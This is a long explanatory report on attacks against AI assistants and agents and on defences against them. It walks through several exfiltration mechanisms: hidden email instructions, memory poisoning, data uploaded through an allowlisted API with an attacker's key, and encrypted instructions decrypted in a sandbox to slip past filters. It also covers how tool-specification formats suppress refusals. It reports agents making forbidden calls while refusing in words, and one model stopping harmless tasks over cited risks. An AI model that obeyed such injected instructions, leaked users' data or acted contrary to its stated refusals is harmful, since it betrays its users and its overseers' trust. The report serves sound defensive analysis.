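Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another attack, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, that combined lasting memory entries with data theft. Microsoft has patched that flaw as well. Researchers demonstrated both attacks, but neither demonstration shows that criminals have planted memory entries in real users' assistants.

Memory also makes attacks harder to reverse than retrieval does. Deleting a malicious email removes it from future searches, but any instruction the assistant has already copied from it into memory remains. The same persistence saves users from repeating themselves.

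### How often injections succeed

Demonstrations of attacks usually don't measure how often they succeed, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ShadowLeak succeeded in 100% of repeated controlled tests. ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's deep research agent when it was connected to Gmail and could browse the web. An email contained invisible instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address with that information in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have recorded it.

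OpenAI's own figures for deep research put the success rate of attacks hidden in text at 0.5% or less after training. Both this figure and the ShadowLeak figure can be correct, because OpenAI tested a prepared set of attacks, while the ShadowLeak figure covers one attack that its designers already knew could work. The versions of the product may also have differed. A low average success rate is good news for someone facing crude, recycled attacks, but it is weak evidence of protection against an expert who keeps revising an attack until it succeeds.

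Even a low success rate can be worrying when attackers can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because near-copies of an email will tend to fail for the same reason. Some messages will also never reach the assistant. But an attacker who varies the wording and targets many companies still gets some of the benefit of repeated attempts, and sending email is cheap.

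Newer products aren't necessarily harder to hijack. In OpenAI's tests of the models alone, ChatGPT agent was worse at resisting data theft than the earlier Operator.

### Criminal interest

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but not that the tools have worked. Researchers reported the EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak flaws privately, and Microsoft patched them with no known victims.

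The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because someone whose assistant leaks a file through a background request may never find out, and their employer may have no record of it. Microsoft can examine its own servers, so its statement that attackers had not accessed user data through EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the absence of complaints.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has responded by letting users give up some of ChatGPT's features in exchange for protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off the following:

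- live web access, with browsing restricted to stored copies of pages
- images in responses
- deep research, including shopping research
- agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites
- network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code
- live connections to outside apps
- file downloads

The setting blocks routes through which data could leak. When browsing uses only stored pages, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's website has nothing to record. Microsoft's assistants leaked data through similar image, file-handling and page-fetching features. A malicious email can't make the model turn a disabled feature back on, so the protection doesn't depend on the model or a filter recognising the attack. OpenAI calls such protection deterministic.

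OpenAI launched the setting on 13 February 2026 for its business, education and healthcare plans, including one for teachers. The company intended it for a small group at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. In June it began offering the setting for personal accounts and to smaller businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

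These restrictions take a lot away from anyone who uses ChatGPT for research. Live search and deep research are among the upgrades that made its answers more accurate and current, and connected apps let it answer from a person's own records. Administrators on the larger plans can keep particular apps, or particular actions within an app, for work that depends on them, but each exception may also restore a way for data to leave.

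Lockdown Mode also doesn't fully prevent prompt injection. A stored web page or uploaded document can still contain instructions that distort the model's answer, even if the model can't send anything out. OpenAI doesn't list memory among the restricted features, so it's unclear how well the setting protects against planted memory entries.

Developers who want to keep these features can reply that better training and system design have already made attacks less likely to work. OpenAI trained deep research to resist prompt injections, which made them less likely to succeed without removing its web access. OpenAI also uses sandboxes, monitoring and checks that prevent data from being sent out through web addresses. For someone planning a holiday, better answers may well justify the small remaining risk.

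The reply is weaker for a company negotiating a merger, because one successful attack could cost more than years of slightly better summaries would save. The company also can't assume its attackers will resemble the ones in OpenAI's tests. It has good reason to use a restricted assistant for the merger documents and an unrestricted one for everything else, as long as the unrestricted one can't open those documents.

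OpenAI doesn't consider the problem solved. When it introduced Lockdown Mode, it also added "Elevated Risk" labels to features such as internet access in Codex, its coding assistant, and acknowledged that the industry's defences did not yet fully address some of the risks. It plans to remove each label once the defences are good enough for general use, but it didn't specify in the announcement how low the success rate of attacks would have to be.

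## Running code

Lockdown Mode cuts ChatGPT's Canvas workspace off from the network, which makes sense for people with confidential information to protect. But running code is one of the simplest ways to make a model more accurate, and most people who use it only want a correct total or a tidy chart.

Letting models run code has opened three ways to misuse them. A user can try to damage the machine that runs the code. A third party can use the code to take the user's data. Code can turn text that a filter couldn't read into instructions that the model follows.

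### Why code makes answers more accurate

A language model writes a number the way it writes a sentence, one token at a time. To multiply 48,317 by 7,926 without showing any working, it has to write the first digits of 382,960,542 before it has worked out the carries that determine them. A model with a code tool writes a one-line program instead. A computer runs it and adds the exact result to the model's input.

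Long lists cause a different kind of error. Suppose a model adds up an expense sheet of 2,000 rows and misreads one row in a thousand. If the slips are independent, the chance of a correct total is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

A program that reads the file doesn't make such slips, though it will give a precise but wrong answer if the model picks the wrong column. When a program crashes, the model can read the error message and try again. The user can also inspect the program afterwards, which is harder to do with a figure the model wrote down.

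Chua (2025) writes in *Running in CIRCLE?* that code tools improve mathematical reasoning and data analysis, and that they have become easy to add. Developers once had to build and maintain their own environment for running code. By 2025 they could change one setting and have OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Mistral run it for them, usually without seeing how the provider had set up the machine.

### What a sandbox isolates

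A code sandbox is an isolated computer environment where a model runs the code it writes. It has its own files, limits on memory and running time, and often no network connection. Chua gives one to two gigabytes as a typical memory limit. Google stopped each program after 30 seconds, while the other providers' documentation listed no such limit. A runaway program can use up the sandbox's resources, but it shouldn't reach the provider's other systems or other customers' files.

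Isolation gives much less protection to the user whose data is inside the sandbox. If someone uploads a contract and a hostile document together, the sandbox holds both, along with any program the model writes because of instructions in the hostile document. The sandbox keeps the data in only if that program cannot communicate with anything outside it.

### Requests to attack the machine

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B would comply with requests to misuse an attached code interpreter, the program that runs their code. One request was to format the host machine's hard drive. Another model judged whether each reply complied. The models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests.

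Those models are now old, and the test measured whether they complied rather than whether their code did damage. A model that writes a program to wipe the hard drive counts as complying, even if the sandbox gives the program no access to the drive. Bhatt and colleagues recommended refusal training as an additional layer of protection, but warned that it can make a model refuse harmless requests.

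Chua both ran the programs and judged the replies. His benchmark, CIRCLE, contains 1,260 prompts meant to exhaust a sandbox's processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty state a task plainly, and the other 1,200 combine 60 further tasks with 20 cover stories, such as calibrating a company's servers. He gave the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google and used GPT-4.1 to classify the outcomes.

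| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered an alternative | Wrote inadequate code | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
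| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

Many of the tasks give a model little reason to refuse, though Chua treats the low refusal rates as a serious weakness. In one of the supposedly malicious tasks, the model has to encode and decode a grid of random numbers for 90 to 150 seconds and count the rounds, which an engineer might do to test a machine's speed. Chua also kept the tasks within the usual limits of these sandboxes so that the test would do no real damage. A timeout can be a sign that the limits work, as when Google's 30-second cut-off stopped any 90-second task on Gemini from finishing.

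The evidence that cover stories weaken a model's defences is thin too. Chua reports that models completed 25.0% of the plain tasks and 16.0% of the disguised ones, and that timeouts rose from 6.7% to 29.3%. Those figures must come from Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, because the seven models together completed about 36% of the tasks. The plain and disguised prompts also contained different tasks, so the cover stories may not explain the difference in results.

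In the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote inadequate code for 37.9% of the tasks, compared with 8.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of tasks that ran to completion or to the time limit was 44.7% for 2.0 Flash and 84.9% for 2.5 Pro, while refusals were only about three percentage points higher for 2.5 Pro, so the weaker model's bad code had been accidentally protecting the machine. OpenAI's models don't show the same pattern with size, since GPT-4.1 ran about as many of the tasks as its smallest version, Nano.

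A provider can cap resources and charge for each session, which contains this kind of abuse without relying on the model. OpenAI charged about three cents a session when Chua ran the tests. The risk offset from wasted computing is therefore probably small. A program escaping its sandbox would be much more serious, but CIRCLE did not test for that.

### Checking the machine afterwards

An agent may write a refusal after its code has already caused damage, so its reply can be misleading about what the code did. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) therefore inspected the machine for effects such as stolen files. It tested six models in two open-source coding agents, OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, inside a container that gave the agents real system privileges.

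The attacks reached the agents in four ways:

- through the user's request
- through the results of a tool
- through an invented history in which the agent had obeyed harmful requests and received praise
- through a trigger word planted in the developer's instructions

Attacks delivered through tool results and invented histories succeeded markedly more often than hostile requests from the user. Ba and colleagues conclude that defences concentrate on what users type and neglect the material an agent gathers for itself. Success also varied with wording, from 62.5% when attacks described what a harmful program should do, to 55.6% when they gave an ordinary instruction and 48.4% when they supplied the code. A defence that looks for dangerous code can miss a description of the same program.

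The two agents' designs affected the results. OpenCodeInterpreter limited the harm from invented histories by isolating its processes, but its rules for executing code could override the model's own safeguards when hostile material came through a tool. More advanced models could recognise and stop some attacks, but they also followed complicated hostile prompts more faithfully.

These success rates assume an attacker who already has extensive access. In the tool-result test on agents that run code automatically, a hostile program replaced the model's own. In the trigger-word test, the attacker could edit the developer's instructions. Someone with that much access has largely broken in already, so the figures are better evidence of how well an agent contains an attack than of how often an outsider would succeed.

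### Claude's file-creation feature

In September 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a sandbox with network access, where it could write and run code to produce spreadsheets, documents and slides. Anthropic's documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information from a conversation to a malicious third party. It advised users to monitor Claude while it worked and to stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Few people who ask for a spreadsheet are likely to watch every command, or to recognise one that sends their data to an attacker.

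By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly services for installing software packages. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way out by reading that list. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, his account of the flaw, explains that the first entry was the address of Anthropic's API, which lets account holders upload files. Hidden instructions could get Claude to upload the user's data with the attacker's account key. The data would then go to the attacker's account, even though the sandbox had contacted only an approved address.

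In the demonstration, the user asked Claude to analyse a document from the attacker. Following instructions hidden in the document, Claude retrieved the user's most recent conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it. One upload could carry 30 megabytes, or roughly 10,000 pages of plain text.

The attack worked on the first attempt, then failed for some time because Claude treated the visible account key as suspicious and refused. It worked again once Rehberger surrounded the hostile instructions with harmless code. The demonstration shows that the theft was possible, but Embrace The Red gives no success rate.

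Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. The case was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process.

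Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's own Anthropic account. This would close the route while keeping file creation and package installation, though Rehberger thought other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the suggestion. In *AI Security Writeups*, elvec1o (2026) describes six successful attempts to send data out of Claude's container and later tests, in April 2026, using pip, a tool that installs Python packages. This is one pseudonymous researcher's account, so it is weak evidence that the problem persisted.

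The accuracy gain and the leak came from different parts of the feature. Adding up a column of figures takes a processor and a file, but no internet connection. A provider can therefore keep most of the improvement in arithmetic and data handling while leaving network access off. Users then can't install packages that the sandbox doesn't already contain, which matters more to a data scientist than to someone checking a household budget.

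Closing every route through which data can leak is still difficult. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* described a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML, the code that defines web pages. Crafted content could use the preview to send out chat data despite Lockdown Mode. The flaw has since been patched.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

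Before an attacker can make an AI system send data out, the hostile instructions have to get in. The Grok attack that Ars Technica covered in August 2026 used the code sandbox to get them in. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that contained encrypted instructions and the key needed to read them. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, the instructions reached the input filter as meaningless characters. Grok then decrypted them in its sandbox and followed them.

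It then gathered the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. It put this information into a web address and opened that address. The user received no warning and did not have to approve anything.

Modern encryption takes a long series of exact calculations to undo, which a model can't do without running code. Grok needed a code tool to read the instructions, whereas GPT-4 could read Base64 unaided.

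The same technique worked as a jailbreak on Gemini. A single prompt led Gemini to decrypt hidden text and then write instructions for an incendiary weapon. Gemini encrypted its answer before displaying it, so the output filter had nothing readable to check either. Adversa AI also used the technique to extract Gemini's system instructions, the standing directions a developer gives a model.

The data theft did not work on Gemini. Rony Utevsky, Adversa's lead researcher, said in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the Python code Gemini runs in its sandbox cannot reach outside websites. On Grok, Adversa says the data left through the browsing tool. Cutting a sandbox off from the network therefore protects the user only if the model has no other tool that will open an address the attacker chooses.

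Adversa did not publish how many attempts it made on either product or how many succeeded. Its success rate on Gemini fell sharply between June and August, but its researchers could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, calls the harm "actual and ongoing", but Adversa reported a demonstration rather than thefts from real users. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated.

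### What the companies did

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August, heard nothing, and published its findings on 20 August without the working text of the attack. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) mentions no response from xAI, probably a loose description of the silence in August. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in the year, did not answer The Register either.

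Adversa never privately warned Google about the Gemini attack it had found, because Google's vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks. Rehberger's report on Claude had first met a similar objection. Programmes that separate software flaws from model misbehaviour have no obvious place for attacks that combine both.

### Why the filters missed the attack

In the attack on Grok, the model could run code but the filter could only read. This complicates Wei and colleagues' principle of safety-capability parity, because a filter as capable as the model could still fail if it can't run code too.

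According to Quanta Magazine, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved a more general result, that a safety system with fewer computing resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. Filters have to be smaller and faster than the models they guard, so some vulnerabilities are hard to avoid. The result doesn't establish how easily an attacker can find a particular weakness, or how much harm it would allow.

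Developers can narrow the gap by checking text again when it leaves the sandbox, since it is readable by then. An attacker might respond by splitting the instructions into several encrypted pieces that mean nothing separately. Utevsky considers this possible but has not demonstrated it. Blocking all encrypted text would be crude, because programmers have many legitimate reasons to decrypt things.

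Adversa also argues that a model gives more weight to the output of its own code than to text from a web page, which would make it more likely to follow the decrypted instructions. Ba and colleagues' results for tool outputs fit this explanation. But Adversa did not report testing the same instructions in plain text with the filter switched off, so the encryption may have helped mainly by hiding the instructions from the filter.

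The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the filter is the main weakness, scanning the sandbox's output should help a great deal. If the model treats its own results as more trustworthy than they are, the developer also has to limit what the model can do after reading outside material. Adversa recommends that a model with no tools or access to private accounts read untrusted pages first and pass on only structured data, such as a date or a price. It also recommends asking the user to approve any new network destination and showing the actual data in the request. A user would be more likely to stop a request that displayed their medical questions than one that mentioned an "access key".

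Adversa sells software that monitors coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The company reports that its software stopped this attack in a test, but developers could apply both recommendations without buying anything.

### What testing before release could have found

CyberSecEval 2 and CIRCLE use fixed lists of prompts, so a developer can run them before giving customers a code tool. They test for weaknesses in how a model and its sandbox handle a direct request. These weaknesses appear whether or not the product can also browse the web or read someone's email.

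Anthropic could also have found Rehberger's route before launch, but not with that kind of test. A check that the sandbox blocked unapproved sites would have passed, because the attack never contacted one. A reviewer could have found the flaw by reading the published list of addresses and considering whose account a request to each one might reach. Claude's ability to search past conversations, another recent addition, then increased the amount of data an attacker could steal.

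The theft from Grok was possible only with a combination of code execution, browsing and private data. Testing the filter alone would have shown an unreadable string passing through, which looks harmless until something decrypts it. Testing the sandbox alone would have shown a program correctly decrypting some text. Testing both together could have revealed the kind of jailbreak that worked on Gemini, but not the theft, because there would have been no private data to steal and no way to send it.

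Part of this attack was predictable. Adversa notes that Rehberger had been demonstrating data theft through code interpreters' outgoing requests since 2023. Using encryption to deliver the instructions was new, and a tester could easily have not thought of it. But a tester can assume that hostile instructions have already reached the model and check what it can then do with the user's data. On Grok, this would have meant placing unencrypted instructions in the sandbox's output and seeing whether the browser opened an outside address containing the user's chat. Such a test covers many delivery methods at once, which helps when a product has too many combinations of features to test them all.

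## Tool calling and guaranteed output formats

When Grok opened a web address, ordinary software had to read the model's text and carry out the request. Such software can fail on text that a person would understand. Given "the third of May, I think", a booking program that expects a date in a fixed format may stop or book the wrong day. Developers therefore trained models to call tools from structured descriptions, and later restricted the models' output to valid formats. These changes made agents much more reliable, but structured descriptions also seem to make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

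### How a tool call works

For each tool, the developer gives the model a specification containing the tool's name, purpose and required inputs. Specifications usually follow a schema, a template that fixes which fields may appear and what kind of value each one holds. Most are written in JSON, a format that represents data as labelled fields inside nested brackets. The model either replies in words or writes a call that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The surrounding program then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

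A missing bracket can make a tool call fail. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time on the company's test of complicated schemas. Training raised a newer model, GPT-4o, to 93%. At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls matches the schema on all ten only about half the time, if failures are independent (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%).

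OpenAI raised GPT-4o's score to 100% with constrained decoding. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to almost zero. Where the schema requires a number, for example, the model can't write a word.

The method also works on small open models. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that it raised the rate of valid output in five of them from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. The method can still fail on very large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that structured output from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic failed every time on a 369-field schema for company filings. Valid output can also contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values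 right.

A strict output format could leave a model no way to refuse, so OpenAI let the model break the schema to do so and added a separate field that flags the refusal to the developer's program. People have still used restricted output formats to get around refusals, and *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) documents this weakness across 14 models.

### From 58% refusals to 3%

*Tool Specifications Matter*, published in July 2026, studies the format of a model's input rather than its output. The researchers took 400 harmful requests from an existing collection of tool-use scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each one to be harmless, changing as little as possible, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

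They then gave harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in two settings. As a chatbot, it received its default instructions and the request. As an agent, it also received a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications. It refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Search agents also refuse less often, but web pages and a multi-step workflow may contribute. Here the researchers could examine the model's internal state just before it wrote its first token, before any tool had returned a result.

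### The refusal direction

A model's internal activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction in that space that is closely tied to refusing. Removing it from chat models' activity mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

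To find this refusal direction r, researchers average the activity for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. A new request with activity h then gets a refusal score:

s = h · r / ‖r‖.

The score is higher when the activity lies further along the refusal direction. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

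The researchers extracted the direction from 70% of the request pairs and tested it on the rest. For Llama as a chatbot, the AUROC was 0.927, so the harmful request scored higher in about 93 of every 100 random pairings. When they applied the same direction to the full agent input, the AUROC fell to 0.740.

About half of that fall seems to come from a change in the direction. A new direction extracted from agent inputs separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.834. Llama could therefore tell them apart better than an AUROC of 0.740 would imply, but partly along a different direction than in chat.

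AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount, even if the model stopped refusing altogether. The fall from 0.927 to 0.740 is therefore evidence of a weaker refusal signal, but it can't by itself explain why refusals almost disappeared.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had distinct directions, although refusals for safety reasons resembled one another.

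### Format, length and meaning

The researchers added the parts of the agent input one at a time, then varied the tool specifications. They used the chatbot's refusal direction throughout. The table shows the AUROC for three small open models.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the agent input's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
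| Chat with role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input, structured specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent input, plain-text specifications | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent input, structured nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications alone lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 on average, roughly three times the effect of the tool-use instructions. *Tool Specifications Matter* attributes an average fall of 0.136 to the specifications, but that figure is the total fall from plain chat, which includes the effects of the other two parts.

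Longer inputs can affect whether a model refuses, but padding the chat input with harmless role descriptions had a much smaller effect, so length doesn't explain most of this result.

To separate format from meaning, the researchers rewrote each specification as plain text. Their example is a tool that looks up the weather:

| Part | Structured format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `"name": "get_weather"` | `get_weather(city, unit)` |
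| Purpose | `"description": "Get the weather for a city."` | Get the weather for a city. |
| Inputs | `"parameters": {"city": {"type": "string"}, "unit": {"type": "string"}}` | city: the target city; unit: the temperature unit |

With plain-text specifications, Llama's AUROC recovered to 0.885, almost exactly what it was with no specifications. In the opposite test, the researchers kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length. This changed little, so the structure seems to matter more than what the tools do.

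The conversion to plain text removed the brackets, nesting, data types and required-field markers together, so the experiment can't show which of them weakens the refusal signal. The researchers suggest that tool-use training teaches models to associate structured specifications with taking action, so that the format becomes a cue to proceed. If so, the same training that makes tool calls reliable would also weaken refusals, but they did not test this explanation.

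### Changing the activity directly

A weaker signal might accompany harmful behaviour without causing it. To test this, the researchers measured how Llama's activity changed when they replaced plain-text specifications with structured ones. For harmful requests, the change pointed away from refusal at every layer. They then subtracted this change while Llama was writing, without changing its input.

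At moderate strength, the subtraction raised refusals from 5.0% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were malformed. The moderate result is good evidence that the format contributes to harmful calls in Llama. The evidence would be stronger if a random change of the same size left refusals unchanged, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

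### Judging the request in plain text

The researchers used these findings to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before any tool runs, the same model is given the request and plain-text versions of the tool specifications, and classifies the request as safe or unsafe to carry out. If it is safe, the agent proceeds with the original structured specifications, so its tool calls stay as reliable as before. If it is unsafe, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal, which the model then continues. Qi and colleagues' work suggests that this helps because a reply that begins with a refusal rarely turns harmful.

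The researchers tested SafeKeep on 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and 176 similar harmless ones. They also tested a version whose judge read the structured specifications instead of plain text, which separates the benefit of using plain text from the benefit of adding a judge. The figures for harmless tasks below are calculated from the reported overall accuracy.

| Model | Harmful refused: no judge | Structured judge | Plain-text judge | Harmless handled correctly: no judge | Structured judge | Plain-text judge |
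|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94% | 57% | 87% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% | 98% | 85% | 89% |

SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6%. Plain text helped Llama greatly, whose structured judge was almost useless, and Gemini modestly. On GPT-5.4-mini, the structured judge refused more harmful requests than SafeKeep did but mishandled 43% of the harmless ones, so plain text still gave better judgment overall.

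The researchers conclude that SafeKeep largely preserves the agent's ability to do its work. Judging by their accuracy figures, however, the share of harmless tasks handled correctly fell noticeably, from about 98% to 89%. Those tasks closely resemble harmful ones, so the loss in everyday use would probably be smaller. SafeKeep also adds a model call to every request.

The researchers also tested indirect prompt injection with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. With SafeKeep, the average attack success rate fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. No attack had succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini without SafeKeep, so all of the improvement came from the other three models.

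The test counted successes only among outputs that the software could read. Without SafeKeep, Llama's output was readable in 36.8% of the simpler attacks, and 22.6% of those outputs did what the attacker wanted, or about 8% of all attempts. Many of the other attempts failed because Llama wrote something unusable, and a guaranteed output format would remove that accidental protection. The researchers also did not report any attacks designed to fool the judge, which a determined attacker would try.

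### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Other studies confirm that an agent's refusals in text don't reliably predict its actions, but the studies give less support to a single explanation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. When given tools, each model made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models.

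Restoring the signal to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma-3-27B, mostly because the model then made no call. In Llama-3.1-70B, tools did not measurably weaken the signal. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so their results can't isolate the effect of the specifications' format.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that seven small open models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. Training the models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in some of them without stopping ordinary tool use. Counting tool calls alone can miss harmful answers. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to another 59.5% without fetching anything.

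### What is known about leading systems

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were near the frontier in February 2026. Most of the requests were jailbreaks, and the agents had tools that exposed sensitive records. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and four others. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. In the runs where models did use a tool, they avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

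Even when the instructions stressed safety, Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. Some of these may be less serious than they look, because in most of the test's domains a model failed if it opened the sensitive records, even if it then declined to share them. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks in all six models, although the models still attempted such calls about as often.

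Newer systems do better. *SEAM* (November 2026) gave agents harmful tasks on a computer, along with harmless versions. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, but it also stopped and cited a risk in 16.0% of the harmless runs. GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at its low effort setting. At high effort, its rate was 0.2%, but 94.7% of those runs never finished, so the lower rate is not evidence of greater safety.

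Developers now test what models do as well as what they say. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1 includes separate tests for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model responds to harmful requests with safer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of indirect prompt injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also retired an older injection test for search and function calling because recent models had saturated it.

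None of these tests compares structured specifications with plain-text ones. *Tool Specifications Matter* examined the internal activity of only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two commercial models in its SafeKeep tests were smaller, cheaper versions. It is therefore unknown whether the format still weakens refusals in the leading models of late 2026. Their developers could test this with fairly little effort by giving an agent the same harmful and harmless requests, once with structured specifications and once with plain-text ones.

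## Fewer mistakes in code and facts

Someone who has talked an agent into a harmful task still needs it to do the work correctly. A new model whose only change is fewer mistakes removes the accidental protection that the older model's errors gave, even though it gives attackers no new method of attack and may refuse harmful requests just as often.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

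| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |

A modest-looking rise from 90% to 99% on a test of single steps makes a model almost seven times as likely to complete a 20-step task without an error. The same increase applies whether the task is to move a company's database to a new server or to steal it.

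The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. Neither assumption holds in real work, and recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If a model that is right 90% of the time can recognise a failed step and try it once more with the same odds, it gets through each step 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and through all 20 steps 82% of the time. A misuser can also restart the whole task. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. Restarting works only when failure has minor consequences, such as a few seconds lost to a crashed program. A failed break-in may alert the target.

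Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that has misunderstood a computer network will get many steps wrong. In the extreme case, where all steps succeed or fail together, 90% reliability per step gives a 90% chance of completing the task. Retrying then helps much less, because the next attempt tends to fail for the same reason.

Some steps are also harder than others. If a model has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 19 steps and a 12% chance on one other, its average reliability per step is above 95%, but it completes the whole task only about 12% of the time. Making the model better at the 19 easy steps would barely raise that rate.

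### The espionage campaign of 2025

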